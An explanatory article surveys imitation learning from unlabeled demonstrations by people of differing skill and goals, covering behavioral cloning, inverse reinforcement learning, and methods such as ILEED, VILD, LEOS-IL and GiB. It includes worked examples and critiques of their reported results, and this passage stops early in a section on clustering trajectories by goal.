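# Learning from unlabeled mixtures of demonstrators with differing skill and goals

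## Learning from demonstrations when nobody says who gave them or why

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of others acting. The recordings might be a year of driving logs from a large fleet of vans, showing each van's speed and position, the traffic around it, and how the driver used the wheel and pedals. Some drivers are clumsy and brake late. Others are skilled but in a hurry, and cut into gaps that a calmer driver would leave alone. The logs do not show which drivers are which, and a late, hard stop could come from either kind. If a system learns from all the logs as though one person had driven every mile, a practice called pooling, it picks up some of the clumsiness and some of the haste, in proportions that nobody chose.

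*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, driving data from electric vehicles whose drivers range widely in skill. A single person's goals can also vary, as with the driver in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011), who wants to reach the store safely on one day and is rushing to a meeting on another.

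An unlabeled log of demonstrations leaves out two properties of each demonstrator, the person or program whose behavior the learner sees. One is the demonstrator's goal, and the other is skill, which is how closely the actions serve that goal. Demonstrators also differ in style. Two drivers may take different lanes through the same junction and serve the same goal equally well, and a learner can easily mistake this for a difference in skill or goals.

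### States, actions and rewards

Nearly all work on the problem uses the same mathematical framework, the Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey its use in economics and machine learning. A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that nothing earlier matters for what comes next. An action $a$ is what the demonstrator does in that state. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. A goal, in this literature, is a reward function $r(s,a)$, which gives a number for how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$.

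A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, such as a single trip in the van.

One more quantity does most of the work. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ now plus the discounted reward that follows if the demonstrator acts as well as possible afterwards:

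$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Braking early for a red light may bring no immediate reward and still have a high $Q$, because it avoids a collision three seconds later.

### Copying the actions, or working out what they were for

The simplest way to use a log is behavioral cloning, which fits a policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as an input and each recorded action as the correct answer. The learner picks the policy that maximizes the sum of $\log \pi(a|s)$ over all recorded pairs. As Rawat and Rust note, this doesn't require the actions to be optimal. The method is therefore widely usable, but it copies poor actions as well as good ones. If four drivers in five stop at an amber light and the fifth speeds up, a faithful clone speeds up one time in five, and the method can't determine whether the fifth driver was late, careless or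 right.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same log and looks for a reward function that explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, arguing that a reward carries over to new situations better than a list of actions does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* retells this argument with a self-driving car. If you know that a driver dislikes hills, you can guess their route through an unfamiliar town. The method also works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and report a 16–24% improvement in global route quality. They believe it is the largest published application of the method to date.

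Many rewards fit the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any log, because it makes every policy optimal. Each method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the candidate rewards. Many methods also restrict the candidates to weighted sums $r(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists features such as speed or distance to the next car, so the learner only has to find the weights $\theta$.

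Later work most often borrows its rule from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories whose average features match those in the log, this method selects the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly and so assumes least beyond the match. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that this distribution has an exponential form. In an environment without randomness, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a route worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The learner then adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. Environments with randomness need a modified version, maximum causal entropy, which *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations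 in General Settings* (2025) also traces to Ziebart.

### A model of imperfect choice

People do not always take the best action, and a model that assumed they did would assign probability zero to most real logs. The usual repair is the Boltzmann choice model:

$$P(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))}$$

$\beta$ is the demonstrator's precision. If a driver has two options whose values differ by 1, the driver picks the better one with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%, at $\beta = 1$. This probability rises to 95% at $\beta = 3$ and falls to 50% at $\beta = 0$. The probability of all the actions in a trajectory is the product of the action probabilities at each step. This model applies randomness to each choice separately, whereas maximum-entropy methods apply it to whole trajectories.

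Precision is a convenient stand-in for skill, but using it means assuming that mistakes are random and that serious ones are rarer than minor ones. A driver who brakes late at every junction does not fit these assumptions well, and a learner that has only this model may well infer that the driver prefers to brake late.

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, the other half of Rawat and Rust's survey, derive the same formula by assuming that people choose perfectly but respond to things the observer cannot see. A low $\beta$ then measures the observer's ignorance, not the driver's ability. For example, the driver may have swerved around a pothole that no sensor recorded. The formula is the same under both interpretations, so calling $\beta$ "skill" is an assumption about the people in the log and about how much of their situation the log captured.

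### Mixtures, and guessing the missing labels

A mixture model describes data that come from several groups when nobody has recorded which group each example came from. Under this model, each trip in the van log begins with a hidden draw that assigns it to the careful group with probability $\rho_1$, the hurried group with probability $\rho_2$, and so on. The trip then follows that group's policy. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is the weighted sum $\sum_k \rho_k P_k(\tau)$, where $P_k(\tau)$ is its probability under group $k$'s policy. The learner has to recover both the shares $\rho_k$ and the policies from the trips alone.

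If the trips were labeled by group, one could fit a policy to each group separately, and if the policies were known, one could match each trip to the policy that makes it most likely. Expectation-maximization, a procedure that Arthur Dempster and colleagues published in 1977, works when both are unknown. It starts from a rough guess at each group's policy and computes the probability that each trip came from each group. If the two groups are equally common and a trip has probability 0.02 under one policy and 0.005 under the other, the trip counts as 80% the first group's and 20% the second's. The procedure then refits each group's policy to all the trips, weighted by those percentages, and repeats both steps. No round makes the data less probable under the model, but the procedure can still settle on a poor answer if the initial guess is bad, so people usually run it several times from different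 guesses. In the clustering algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, the refitting step is itself a run of inverse reinforcement learning.

### The general problem

Put these pieces together and each trajectory comes from a hidden pair: a goal $r$ and a precision $\beta$. If $p(r,\beta)$ is how common each pair is in the population, the learner sees samples from

$$P(\tau) = T(\tau)\,\sum_{r}\sum_{\beta} p(r,\beta)\,\prod_t \pi_{r,\beta}(a_t|s_t)$$

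where $T(\tau)$ collects the environment's own chances, which are the same whoever is acting. It never sees the terms of the sum separately. Many methods shrink the problem by holding one of the two fixed. They assume a single goal and let precision vary, or they let goals vary and give everyone the same precision, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did when they set $\beta$ to 0.5 throughout.

The sum can make a mixed fleet look like a fleet of identical drivers. If half the drivers have $\beta = 3$ and the other half have $\beta = 0$, the better option in the earlier two-option choice wins 73% of the time across the fleet, about the same as if every driver had $\beta = 1$. The difference appears only when the log links two such choices to the same driver. Both choices are then right about 58% of the time in the mixed fleet, compared with 53% for the identical drivers.

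### Three grades of "unlabeled"

Papers use the word "unlabeled" for logs that tie choices together to very different degrees.

Of the logs that don't record skill or goals, the most informative have identity labels, which show which trajectories came from the same demonstrator. Several leading methods need these labels. In the chess example in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022), the learner is told who played which game but not how good anyone is, and the method (ILEED) uses the players' identities to infer their skill. Pan and colleagues describe their demonstrations as unlabeled, but their method (LEOS-IL) begins by training a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state and action. A company that had removed driver numbers from its logs for privacy could not use either method.

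A sparser log records whole trajectories without identifying who produced them. Each trip has one goal throughout, and nothing links it to any other trip. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues work with this kind of log. It is arguably the more natural choice for learning goals, because their one driver has two intentions, and a learner that assumed that each driver has a fixed goal would get this driver wrong. Skill is harder to estimate from such a log because the learner has only a single trip to judge by.

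Logs are hardest to learn from when the demonstrator's goal changes partway through. For example, a van driver may hurry until the last parcel is delivered, then drive slowly back to the depot. The learner has to infer when the goal changed as well as the goals before and after, and it has fewer choices from which to infer each goal. A method that assigns whole trajectories to groups will either attribute the entire trip to one goal or infer a compromise between the two that the driver never had.

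### The recordings that researchers use

Much of the human data comes from people controlling robot arms remotely. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019) had 54 people steer real arms from a distance, using a smartphone as the controller and a web browser for the view. In one week they collected 2,144 demonstrations, totaling over 111 hours, of three tasks: finding objects in a cluttered bin, stacking cups and bowls into a tower, and spreading out laundry. Some users finished much faster than others. Users also got faster with practice, so a method that gives each person one fixed skill level would treat their early and late demonstrations as equally skilled.

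Style also varied. One person flattened a towel by laying down a side and pushing the remaining flap open, another by lifting and dragging a corner. On the tower task, time spent did not indicate skill, because most users insisted on using all five minutes to build higher. Behavioral cloning on the entire laundry set failed, and the team blamed the diversity of the demonstrations. They had some success after restricting the data to the segments in which the arm moves to a corner of the towel and lifts it.

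The Robomimic multi-human set is smaller and tidier. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected 50 demonstrations per task from each of six operators. They rated two operators "better", two "okay" and two "worse". A researcher can hide these ratings from the learner and check its estimates against them afterwards. For comparison, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. The multi-human set was still in use in 2026, for instance in *Freeze, Don't Clone*.

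The table gives success rates on a simulated task in which the robot must fit a square nut over a rod.

| Training data | Plain behavioral cloning | Cloning with a memory of recent steps |
|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator, 200 demonstrations | 79% | 84% |
| All six operators, 300 demonstrations | 53% | 78% |
| The two "better" operators only, 100 demonstrations | 59% | 66% |

Adding 200 demonstrations from weaker operators to the 100 good ones did not help plain cloning and may have hurt it, though the six-point drop is within the noise of three training runs. The same addition helped the policy with memory a good deal, so these results don't justify simply throwing out weak demonstrators' data. Because everyone in the dataset was doing the same assigned task, it is useful for testing estimates of skill but not much use for studying differences in goal.

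Chess offers far more data. The open database of Lichess, a free online chess site, held 7.9 billion rated standard games up to June 2026, each with both players' names and ratings. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is unexpected. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) reports an average rating of 1525 on the site, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Because ratings are an independent measure of skill, researchers can withhold them from the learner and later compare them with its estimates.

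Beliaev and colleagues tested their method on chess endgames with only kings and pawns, but they first grouped the players into five rating bands and estimated one expertise level per band. Each "demonstrator" was therefore a fifth of the player pool, already sorted by strength, and distinguishing these groups is much easier than telling individual players apart.

Even in chess, players can have different goals. McIlroy-Young and colleagues left the fastest games out of their study because players in them often care more about not running out of time than about finding good moves. The database records how much time each player had, but not which of these goals the player was pursuing.

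## Differences in skill, and how to estimate them when everyone wants the same thing

If every van driver in the log has the same goal, two drivers who act differently in the same situation differ only in how well they pursue it, apart from harmless differences of style. The precision β of the Boltzmann model is one measure of this skill. Three methods that estimate skill from demonstrations, ILEED, VILD and LEOS-IL, each define it differently, and each definition depends on an assumption about what mistakes look like.

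ILEED treats an imperfect driver as someone who follows the best policy part of the time and acts at random otherwise. VILD assumes the driver always intends the right action but executes it with random error, such as turning the wheel thirteen degrees instead of ten. LEOS-IL assumes a good policy and a bad one, and defines a driver's skill as the share of their recorded actions that came from the good one. Only LEOS-IL's definition fits a driver who brakes late at every junction, because that driver is not acting at random and their braking does not scatter around the right moment.

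### Error rates without an answer key

The basic idea predates these methods. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate how often each of several observers is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. According to Beliaev and colleagues, this line of work uses expectation-maximization to estimate each person's error rate, and later researchers applied similar approaches to crowdsourced image labeling. These methods use agreement in place of known answers, so annotators who usually agree with the others get more weight.

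Suppose we currently estimate that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, and that "yes" and "no" are equally common. The reliable annotator answers yes and the other two answer no. The probability of yes is then proportional to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and that of no to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. So yes is correct with probability 80%, even though the majority said no.

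Sequential behavior makes this harder. Annotators can all look at the same images, but as Beliaev and colleagues point out, demonstrators may never visit the same states, because their actions determine which states they reach. A driver who brakes early never gets into the skid that a late braker has to steer out of, so the log can't be used to compare how the two handle skids. Also, an image has one right label, but the best policy may sometimes choose one lane and sometimes another that is equally good, in which case disagreement doesn't indicate error.

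Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) describe in *VILD* how errors compound when a policy copies actions. The policy makes a small error, arrives in a state that no recording covers, and makes a bigger error there. They expect this problem to be worse with mixed demonstrators, since experts and amateurs tend to visit very different states.

### ILEED and skill that depends on the situation

ILEED gives each demonstrator a separate skill level in every state:

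$$\rho(s,\omega_i) = \sigma\big(\langle f_\phi(s),\,\omega_i\rangle\big)$$

Here $f_\phi$ is a neural network that turns a state into a short list of numbers, the state's embedding. Each number represents how much some ability matters in that state. The list $\omega_i$ holds demonstrator $i$'s aptitude for each of those abilities. The angle brackets multiply matching entries and add up the results, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. (This $\rho$ is a skill level and has nothing to do with the group shares $\rho_k$ in a mixture model.)

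The demonstrator's policy is then a blend of the best policy $\pi^*$ and a uniformly random choice among the $|A|$ available actions:

$$\pi_i(a|s) = \rho\,\pi^*(a|s) + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}$$

If there are four actions and one of them is clearly best, a demonstrator with skill 0.6 picks it 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. This model makes disastrous mistakes as common as trivial ones, whereas the Boltzmann model makes them rarer. For continuous controls such as a steering wheel, ILEED keeps the best policy's average actions and widens the spread around them as skill falls.

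The learner knows neither the best policy nor anyone's skill, so it fits everything at once, choosing the policy parameters $\theta$, the network $\phi$ and the aptitudes $\omega$ that maximize

$$\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log\big[\rho(s,\omega_i)\,\pi_\theta(a|s) + (1-\rho(s,\omega_i))/|A|\big]$$

where $D_i$ is the set of state-action pairs from demonstrator $i$. If every skill level is 1, this reduces to ordinary behavioral cloning.

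Beliaev and colleagues work through an example with three states and two demonstrators. The first state requires one ability, the second requires both, and the third requires only the other. In the third state, the best policy picks the right action 80% of the time. The demonstrator who is weak there has an aptitude of −1.79, which the sigmoid converts to a skill of about 0.14, and picks the right action only 40% of the time. Cloning averages the two demonstrators and picks it 60% of the time. ILEED can recover the 80% policy because the data are more probable under one expert and one weak demonstrator than under two identical mediocre ones.

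However, a different explanation can sometimes fit the same log equally well. Suppose there are two actions and the best policy always picks the first. A demonstrator with skill 0.6 picks it 80% of the time, and one with skill 0.3 picks it 65% of the time. If the best policy instead picks the first action only 80% of the time, skills of 1 and 0.5 produce the same behavior. These are the original skills divided by 0.6, and the noisier best policy offsets the increase.

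Beliaev and colleagues prove a lemma about when such a rival account is impossible. It takes for granted that the learner already has the correct state embeddings, that its family of policies includes the best one, and that every demonstrator has some chance of reaching every state. The best policy is then the only one that maximizes the likelihood if two things hold for every state $s_0$. First, its embedding is a weighted sum of other states' embeddings, $f_\phi(s_0) = \sum_k \alpha_k f_\phi(s_k)$. Second, no set of constants with $C_0 \neq 1$ satisfies the following equation for all demonstrators at once:

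$$\sigma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\rho(s_0,\omega_i)}{C_0}\right) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\rho(s_k,\omega_i)}{C_k}\right)$$

Each $C_k$ is the factor by which the rival account rescales everyone's skill in state $s_k$. If a busy junction requires the abilities needed at a roundabout plus those needed at a merge, a driver's skill at the junction follows from their skill at the other two, so the learner can't adjust it freely to accommodate a noisier policy. Each extra demonstrator adds another equation that the same constants must satisfy, so rival accounts become harder to find as the group grows.

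The lemma does not help when each person has a single skill level everywhere, since one common factor then satisfies every equation. The skill levels are then meaningful only relative to one another. Beliaev and colleagues used this single-level version in three of their four experiments, after finding that letting skill vary by state didn't improve the results. A learner that always takes the most probable action still acts correctly, because mixing in uniform noise never changes which action is most probable.

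### How well ILEED works

Beliaev and colleagues first tested ILEED in small grid worlds with simulated demonstrators. In a world full of obstacles, with one demonstrator's skill set to 0.99 and the other nine at 0.01, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 and cloning earned 0.18. Cloning earned only 0.63 even when all ten demonstrators were at 0.99, so discounting the bad demonstrators cannot explain the whole gap. When the task was to fetch a key and open a door, ILEED earned only 0.57 with the same mix of skills. All the simulated mistakes were uniformly random, as the model assumes, so the tests show that the fitting procedure can work but not that people make mistakes in this way.

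The human data came from the Robomimic task of fitting a square nut over a rod, recorded by the six operators whom Mandlekar and colleagues had graded. The learner received the operator's identity for each demonstration but not the grades. The baseline is BC-RNN, the version of behavioral cloning with a memory of recent steps. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Operators in the training data | BC-RNN | ILEED |
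|---|---|---|
| "Worse" only | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| "Okay" only | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| "Better" only | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| "Worse" and "okay" | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| "Worse" and "better" | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| "Okay" and "better" | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Average of the seven | 61.6 | 66.4 |

The paper claims that ILEED wins in every setting, but on the full dataset it only ties. Its lead also shrinks as the operators' grades become more varied, from about seven points when all the operators have the same grade to about four with two grades and none with three. That is odd for a method meant to tell strong operators from weak ones. Operators with the same grade may still differ, and each figure averages only three training runs, so the pattern could be noise. Still, these results only weakly support the claim that the skill estimates produced the gain.

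The three-skill test provides better evidence. Beliaev and colleagues joined three grid worlds end to end and simulated three demonstrators, each an expert in one world and almost entirely random in the other two. ILEED averaged 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for plain cloning. It scored only 0.19 without state-dependent skill and 0.10 without identity labels, so it needed both. ILEED had to estimate which demonstrator to copy in each world, whereas a learner can sometimes beat its demonstrators just by averaging out their errors. Its advantage over the best demonstrator disappeared as the demonstrators improved. When they acted well half the time outside their specialty, the best of them scored 0.90 and ILEED scored 0.86.

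Beliaev and colleagues sorted chess players into five rating bands, and ILEED estimated their skills, from the lowest band to the highest, as 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. Five bands would fall in the right order by chance once in 120 tries, so ILEED probably detected something real, although the top two bands are practically tied. Taken literally, 0.92 means that the weakest fifth of players follow the best policy 92% of the time, which is plausible only because ILEED learned its "best" policy from the same players. That policy was poor, losing the equivalent of 3.3 pawns per move according to the chess engine Stockfish, compared with 4.0 for cloning.

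### VILD and the unsteady hand

ILEED learns from recordings alone, so its errors can compound. VILD is meant to avoid this by learning a reward function and then training an agent on it in a simulator, where the agent can visit states that the demonstrators never reached. Like ILEED, VILD needs identity labels.

In VILD's model the demonstrator looks at the state, chooses an action $a$ from the best policy, and then carries out a slightly different action $u$. Only $u$ appears in the log. The difference between the two is Gaussian noise with covariance $C_k$, which describes how unsteady demonstrator $k$ is in each control, such as the steering or the brake. A small covariance means high skill. Tangkaratt and colleagues put this into the maximum-entropy model, so that the probability of a trajectory from demonstrator $k$ is

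$$P_k(\tau) \propto T(\tau) \prod_t \int \exp\big(r(s_t,a)\big)\; \mathcal{N}(u_t \,|\, a, C_k)\; da$$

The integral runs over every action the demonstrator might have intended. It requires too much computation for a robot with many joints, so VILD trains a network to estimate the intended action behind each recorded one. The network's estimates give a lower bound on the quantity the method needs, and training tightens this bound, which is why the method is called "variational". A good estimate has a high reward and lies close to the recorded action, and $C_k$ sets the balance between the two.

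Suppose the reward falls off as half the square of the distance from a steering angle of zero, and the recorded angle is 2. If the demonstrator's noise has a variance of 0.1, the most probable intended angle is about 1.8, so the learner treats the recording as nearly accurate. If the variance is 4, the most probable intended angle is 0.4, and the learner attributes most of the turn to clumsiness. Taken too far, this would let the learner attribute everyone's actions to noise, so Tangkaratt and colleagues had to add a penalty on large covariances.

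VILD was tested on four simulated robots. The ten demonstrators in each test were copies of one well-trained policy with different amounts of noise (standard deviation 0.01 to 1.0). On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the noiseless policy scored 4,624 and the five noisiest copies each scored under 600. From this mixture, VILD learned a policy that scored 4,559, while the best rival method scored 1,244. VILD also clearly beat the best rival on Ant, a four-legged robot, by 3,719 to 1,417, and on the two-legged Walker2d, by 3,470 to 1,795.

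Humanoid, the most complicated of the four robots, was the exception. VILD scored 3,781 there, behind two rivals with 4,274 and 4,047. Tangkaratt and colleagues suspect the cause was importance sampling, a shortcut in which the learner draws more often on the demonstrators it currently rates as skilled. Without it, VILD scored 4,840 on Humanoid but did much worse on the other three robots, falling to 1,848 on HalfCheetah.

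InfoGAIL, one of the competing methods, learns a policy with several modes that can match different demonstrators. It did well in some modes but badly on average, because the data contained nothing to show which modes belonged to the experts. To perform well, a learner therefore needs both a way to separate demonstrators into groups and a basis for preferring one group.

VILD ranked its ten demonstrators accurately by noise level, and its estimates of the noise were quite close except for the clumsiest demonstrators. To test VILD when its model is wrong, Tangkaratt and colleagues repeated the experiments with noise that grows over time and with the size of the movement, as it does in human motor control. With importance sampling, the scores held up well, at 4,394 on HalfCheetah and 4,600 on Humanoid. But this noise was still centered on the right action. The tests do not cover more serious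 violations of the model, such as a driver who always turns the wheel too little. The published version, *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations* (2020), describes the method as easy to add to existing reinforcement-learning software, but a company with only driving logs would still need a simulator in which the agent can practice.

### LEOS-IL, or learning quality from who acted

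Pan and colleagues allow mistakes to follow a pattern. Their method, LEOS-IL, assumes that each recorded state-action pair came from either a good policy or a bad one, that all the demonstrators share both policies, and that demonstrators differ only in how much of their data comes from each. If $d_{\text{good}}(s,a)$ and $d_{\text{bad}}(s,a)$ are how often the two policies produce a given pair, demonstrator $i$ produces it with frequency

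$$P_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\, d_{\text{good}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\, d_{\text{bad}}(s,a)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the demonstrator's skill. The bad policy does not have to be random. It can brake late at every junction.

The pairs aren't labeled as good or bad, so LEOS-IL uses its classifier's predictions of which demonstrator produced each one. If two demonstrators have equal amounts of data and skills of 0.9 and 0.1, a pair that only the good policy produces came from the first demonstrator with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. For a pair that only the bad policy produces, the probability is 10%. If the classifier gives 50%, the pair is as likely to be good as bad. Anyone who knows the two skills can therefore convert the prediction of who acted into a score for how good the action was.

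Since the skills are also unknown, LEOS-IL alternates between two updates. It starts with random skill levels between 0.1 and 0.9 and trains the scoring model as if they were correct. It then sets each demonstrator's skill to the fraction of their pairs that score above 0.5, and repeats. Some runs end with everyone at nearly the same skill. Pan and colleagues treat this as a failure and restart, which would discard a correct answer if the demonstrators were equally good. The procedure can also settle with good and bad swapped, which an expert corrects by judging a handful of pairs.

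In the second stage, the agent learns online, by acting in a simulator. The reward is $-\log(1-f(s,a))$, where the score $f(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a pair is good. The scoring model keeps training, with the agent's attempts as examples of bad behavior, and regularly relabels the highest-scoring fraction of the demonstrations as good. Calling the agent's attempts bad becomes wrong once the agent is competent, so the relabeling has to stop when the set of good pairs settles. Without that stopping rule, the agent's score on Ant fell from 6,085 to 2,130.

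The score of 6,085 came from training on data from six simulated demonstrators with skills spread between 0.1 and 0.9. On the same data, ILEED scored 1,428 and plain cloning scored 1,342. The good policy behind the demonstrations scored 6,766 and the bad one 1,266, so ILEED barely beat the bad policy. Practice in a simulator does not explain the difference by itself, because GAIL, an imitation method that practices in the same simulator but trusts all demonstrations equally, scored 1,387. When Pan and colleagues gave GAIL only the good pairs, it scored 5,660.

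ILEED did badly here largely because the bad policy's mistakes were consistent rather than random. Pan and colleagues took that policy from an early point in the good policy's training, and a half-trained policy makes the same mistakes in the same places. With continuous controls, ILEED models a weak demonstrator's actions as widely scattered around the right one. Actions clustered tightly around a wrong one do not fit that model, so the learned "best" policy can include them. Pan and colleagues also blame ILEED's need for demonstrators to cover the same states, its lack of practice in the environment, and the instability of fitting policy and skills jointly, but their experiments do not separate these causes.

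Some of the gap also depends on when training stopped. On Swimmer, another simulated robot, ILEED's best policy at any point in training scored 345, ahead of LEOS-IL's 305, but its last five policies averaged only 17. Someone without access to the true reward could not have identified the best policy. On Ant, even ILEED's best policy reached only 2,189.

LEOS-IL has a harder task when every demonstrator is bad. Pan and colleagues tested this by narrowing the range of skills to between 0.05 and 0.15, so that only a tenth of the data came from the good policy. This is difficult because, with two demonstrators at 0.15 and 0.05, a good pair comes from the first with probability 75% and a bad pair with probability 47%, a much smaller difference than 90% against 10%. First-stage precision, the share of pairs labeled good that were good, fell from almost 100% to 52% on Ant and to between 43% and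 79% across the four robots. The six estimated skills on Ant ran from 0.15 to 0.25, all about 0.1 too high but in the right order.

The second stage fixed most of this. Precision on Ant rose to 98% and the final score was 5,932, almost as good as with the wider range of skills. But Pan and colleagues had set the fraction of data that LEOS-IL relabels as good to the true fraction, 10%, which nobody would know for a real log. At 15% the score dropped to 3,663, and at 20% to 1,757. Guessing too low did little harm, since the score at 5% was still 5,888. A user who had some idea of how bad the data were could therefore guess low instead of finding the true fraction.

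Other assumptions would be harder to meet outside a simulator. To estimate the skills, LEOS-IL needs some data points that are certain to be good and some that are certain to be bad. That is plausible for two very different simulated policies, but a mediocre driver occasionally does almost everything an expert driver does. Differences in style may be an even bigger problem. These simulated demonstrators all drew on the same two policies, so they differed only in skill. If a real driver always keeps to the left of the lane, a classifier can use this habit to recognize them, and LEOS-IL may treat it as evidence about quality.

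### Unusual ways of acting that are not mistakes

*Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) addresses the style problem more directly. Its method assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones, so a mistake is something most people don't do, and it needs no identity labels. This makes it hard to tell mistakes from good demonstrations that are merely unusual.

GiB begins with Behavior Cloning for Error Discovery (BED), an earlier method from the same researchers, which gives each demonstration a weight while it learns to imitate. BED lowers a demonstration's weight if its actions differ from what most others do in similar states, or if its path or endpoint is unusual. The user has to supply the expected number of good demonstrations. GiB then cuts every demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up a coffee pod and putting it in the machine. For each subtask, it learns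 the typical range of states from the demonstrations that kept their weight and discards the segments that stray furthest from that range. If somebody fumbles the coffee pod but closes the lid properly, GiB keeps only the lid-closing segment.

In one test, the task was to move a pot by either handle. Sojib and colleagues collected 20 demonstrations with the left handle, 20 with the right and 20 with errors. BED flagged all the faulty demonstrations and kept both ways of grasping. It also learned an internal representation that grouped the left-handle and right-handle demonstrations in one cluster, whereas the other representations they tried separated them. A second filtering method, DemInf, also found all the faulty demonstrations. These results do not cover the complete GiB procedure, and the two valid grasps were equally common. If only three people in sixty had used the left handle, majority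 behavior would have been a much less reliable guide.

Keeping the good parts of bad demonstrations did seem to help. Sojib and colleagues mixed an expert's recordings with those of five people aged 31 to 61 who had no technical or gaming background, and trained a policy on four simulated tasks. The average success rate was 65% with all the data, 71% after discarding the demonstrations known to be bad, and 73% with GiB. On a real robot arm that had to put a piece of broccoli in a drawer, GiB reached 70% and BED 45%. Training on only the good demonstrations gave 15%, the same as training on everything. Strangely, this perfect filtering did much worse than BED, which approximates it. The figures are rough, with 20 to 40 trials per condition. The bad demonstrations on the real robot also came from two of the researchers, who imitated typical errors for safety.

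GiB handles differences in how people reach the goal, but not in the goal itself. It counts a demonstration that ends in an unusual place as faulty by definition, so someone who carried the pot to the sink to wash it would look just like someone who had failed to put it on the serving area.

### The consistent minority

ILEED has the same flaw, as a small example shows. In the example's only state, there are four possible actions; eight people always choose $a_1$ and two always choose $a_2$. The data contain one choice from each person. Pooling fits a policy that picks $a_1$ 80% of the time and $a_2$ 20% of the time, which gives the data a log-likelihood of 8 ln 0.8 + 2 ln 0.2 = −5.00.

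ILEED can fit the choices better by making $a_1$ the correct action and giving the eight demonstrators who chose it a skill of 1 and the two who chose $a_2$ a skill of 0. Each of the eight choices then has probability 1, and each of the other two has probability 1/4, the chance of picking $a_2$ at random. The log-likelihood is 2 ln 0.25 = −2.77, the highest that ILEED's model allows. If $a_2$ were the correct action instead, the eight would be the ones choosing at random, and the log-likelihood would be 8 ln 0.25 = −11.09.

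So ILEED estimates that the two people have zero skill, meaning that they choose at random, although they always choose $a_2$. More data do not change this estimate. If everyone makes ten choices, someone choosing at random would pick $a_2$ all ten times only about once in a million, but ILEED's estimate is still zero. Its model contains only one best policy, and as long as that policy picks $a_1$, any skill above zero makes $a_2$ less probable than it is under random choice.

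The two people may be making the same mistake every time, or they may be excellent at something the other eight don't care about, such as avoiding a school by taking the quiet road to the depot instead of the fast one. ILEED can't represent the second possibility because its demonstrators differ only in skill. LEOS-IL uses two policies and could separate the two people from the eight, but it would have to label one policy bad, and the expert who judges the handful of pairs would in effect decide whose goal counts. A model can describe both groups as competent only if it gives them different rewards. It can either sort people into groups with separate goals or, like the later method IRLEED, give each person a reward bias as well as a skill level.

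## Differences in goal, and how to estimate them when everyone is competent

Methods for learning several goals assume that all demonstrators act equally well and attribute differences in behavior to differences in what people want. They would give the two people who always take the quiet road a reward function of their own.

Two demonstrators have different goals if their reward functions differ in a way that changes which actions are best. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change the goal, because the same actions stay best.

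Demonstrators who differ only in style have the same reward function. Two drivers who take different lanes through a junction have the same goal as long as neither would give anything up for their lane. If a stopped bus blocks the left lane and one driver waits behind it rather than move over, that driver evidently wants to be on the left, so the two differ in goal. We can't distinguish these cases from a log in which no lane is blocked. A learner that has "left lane" among its reward features will usually treat the habit as a goal anyway, because a reward for the left lane makes the recorded choices more probable.

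A driver's goal can change from trip to trip, so most methods assign a goal to each trajectory rather than to each driver, and don't need labels saying who drove. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) gives the example of taxi drivers who take different routes between the same two places because one passenger wants a cheap ride and another a fast one.

### Sorting trips by their purpose

Much of the later work builds on the clustering algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. The user supplies the trajectories, the reward features, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and the number of goals $K$. The algorithm starts by giving each goal $j$ random reward weights $\theta_j$ and a random share $\rho_j$ of the trajectories, then alternates between the two steps of expectation-maximization.

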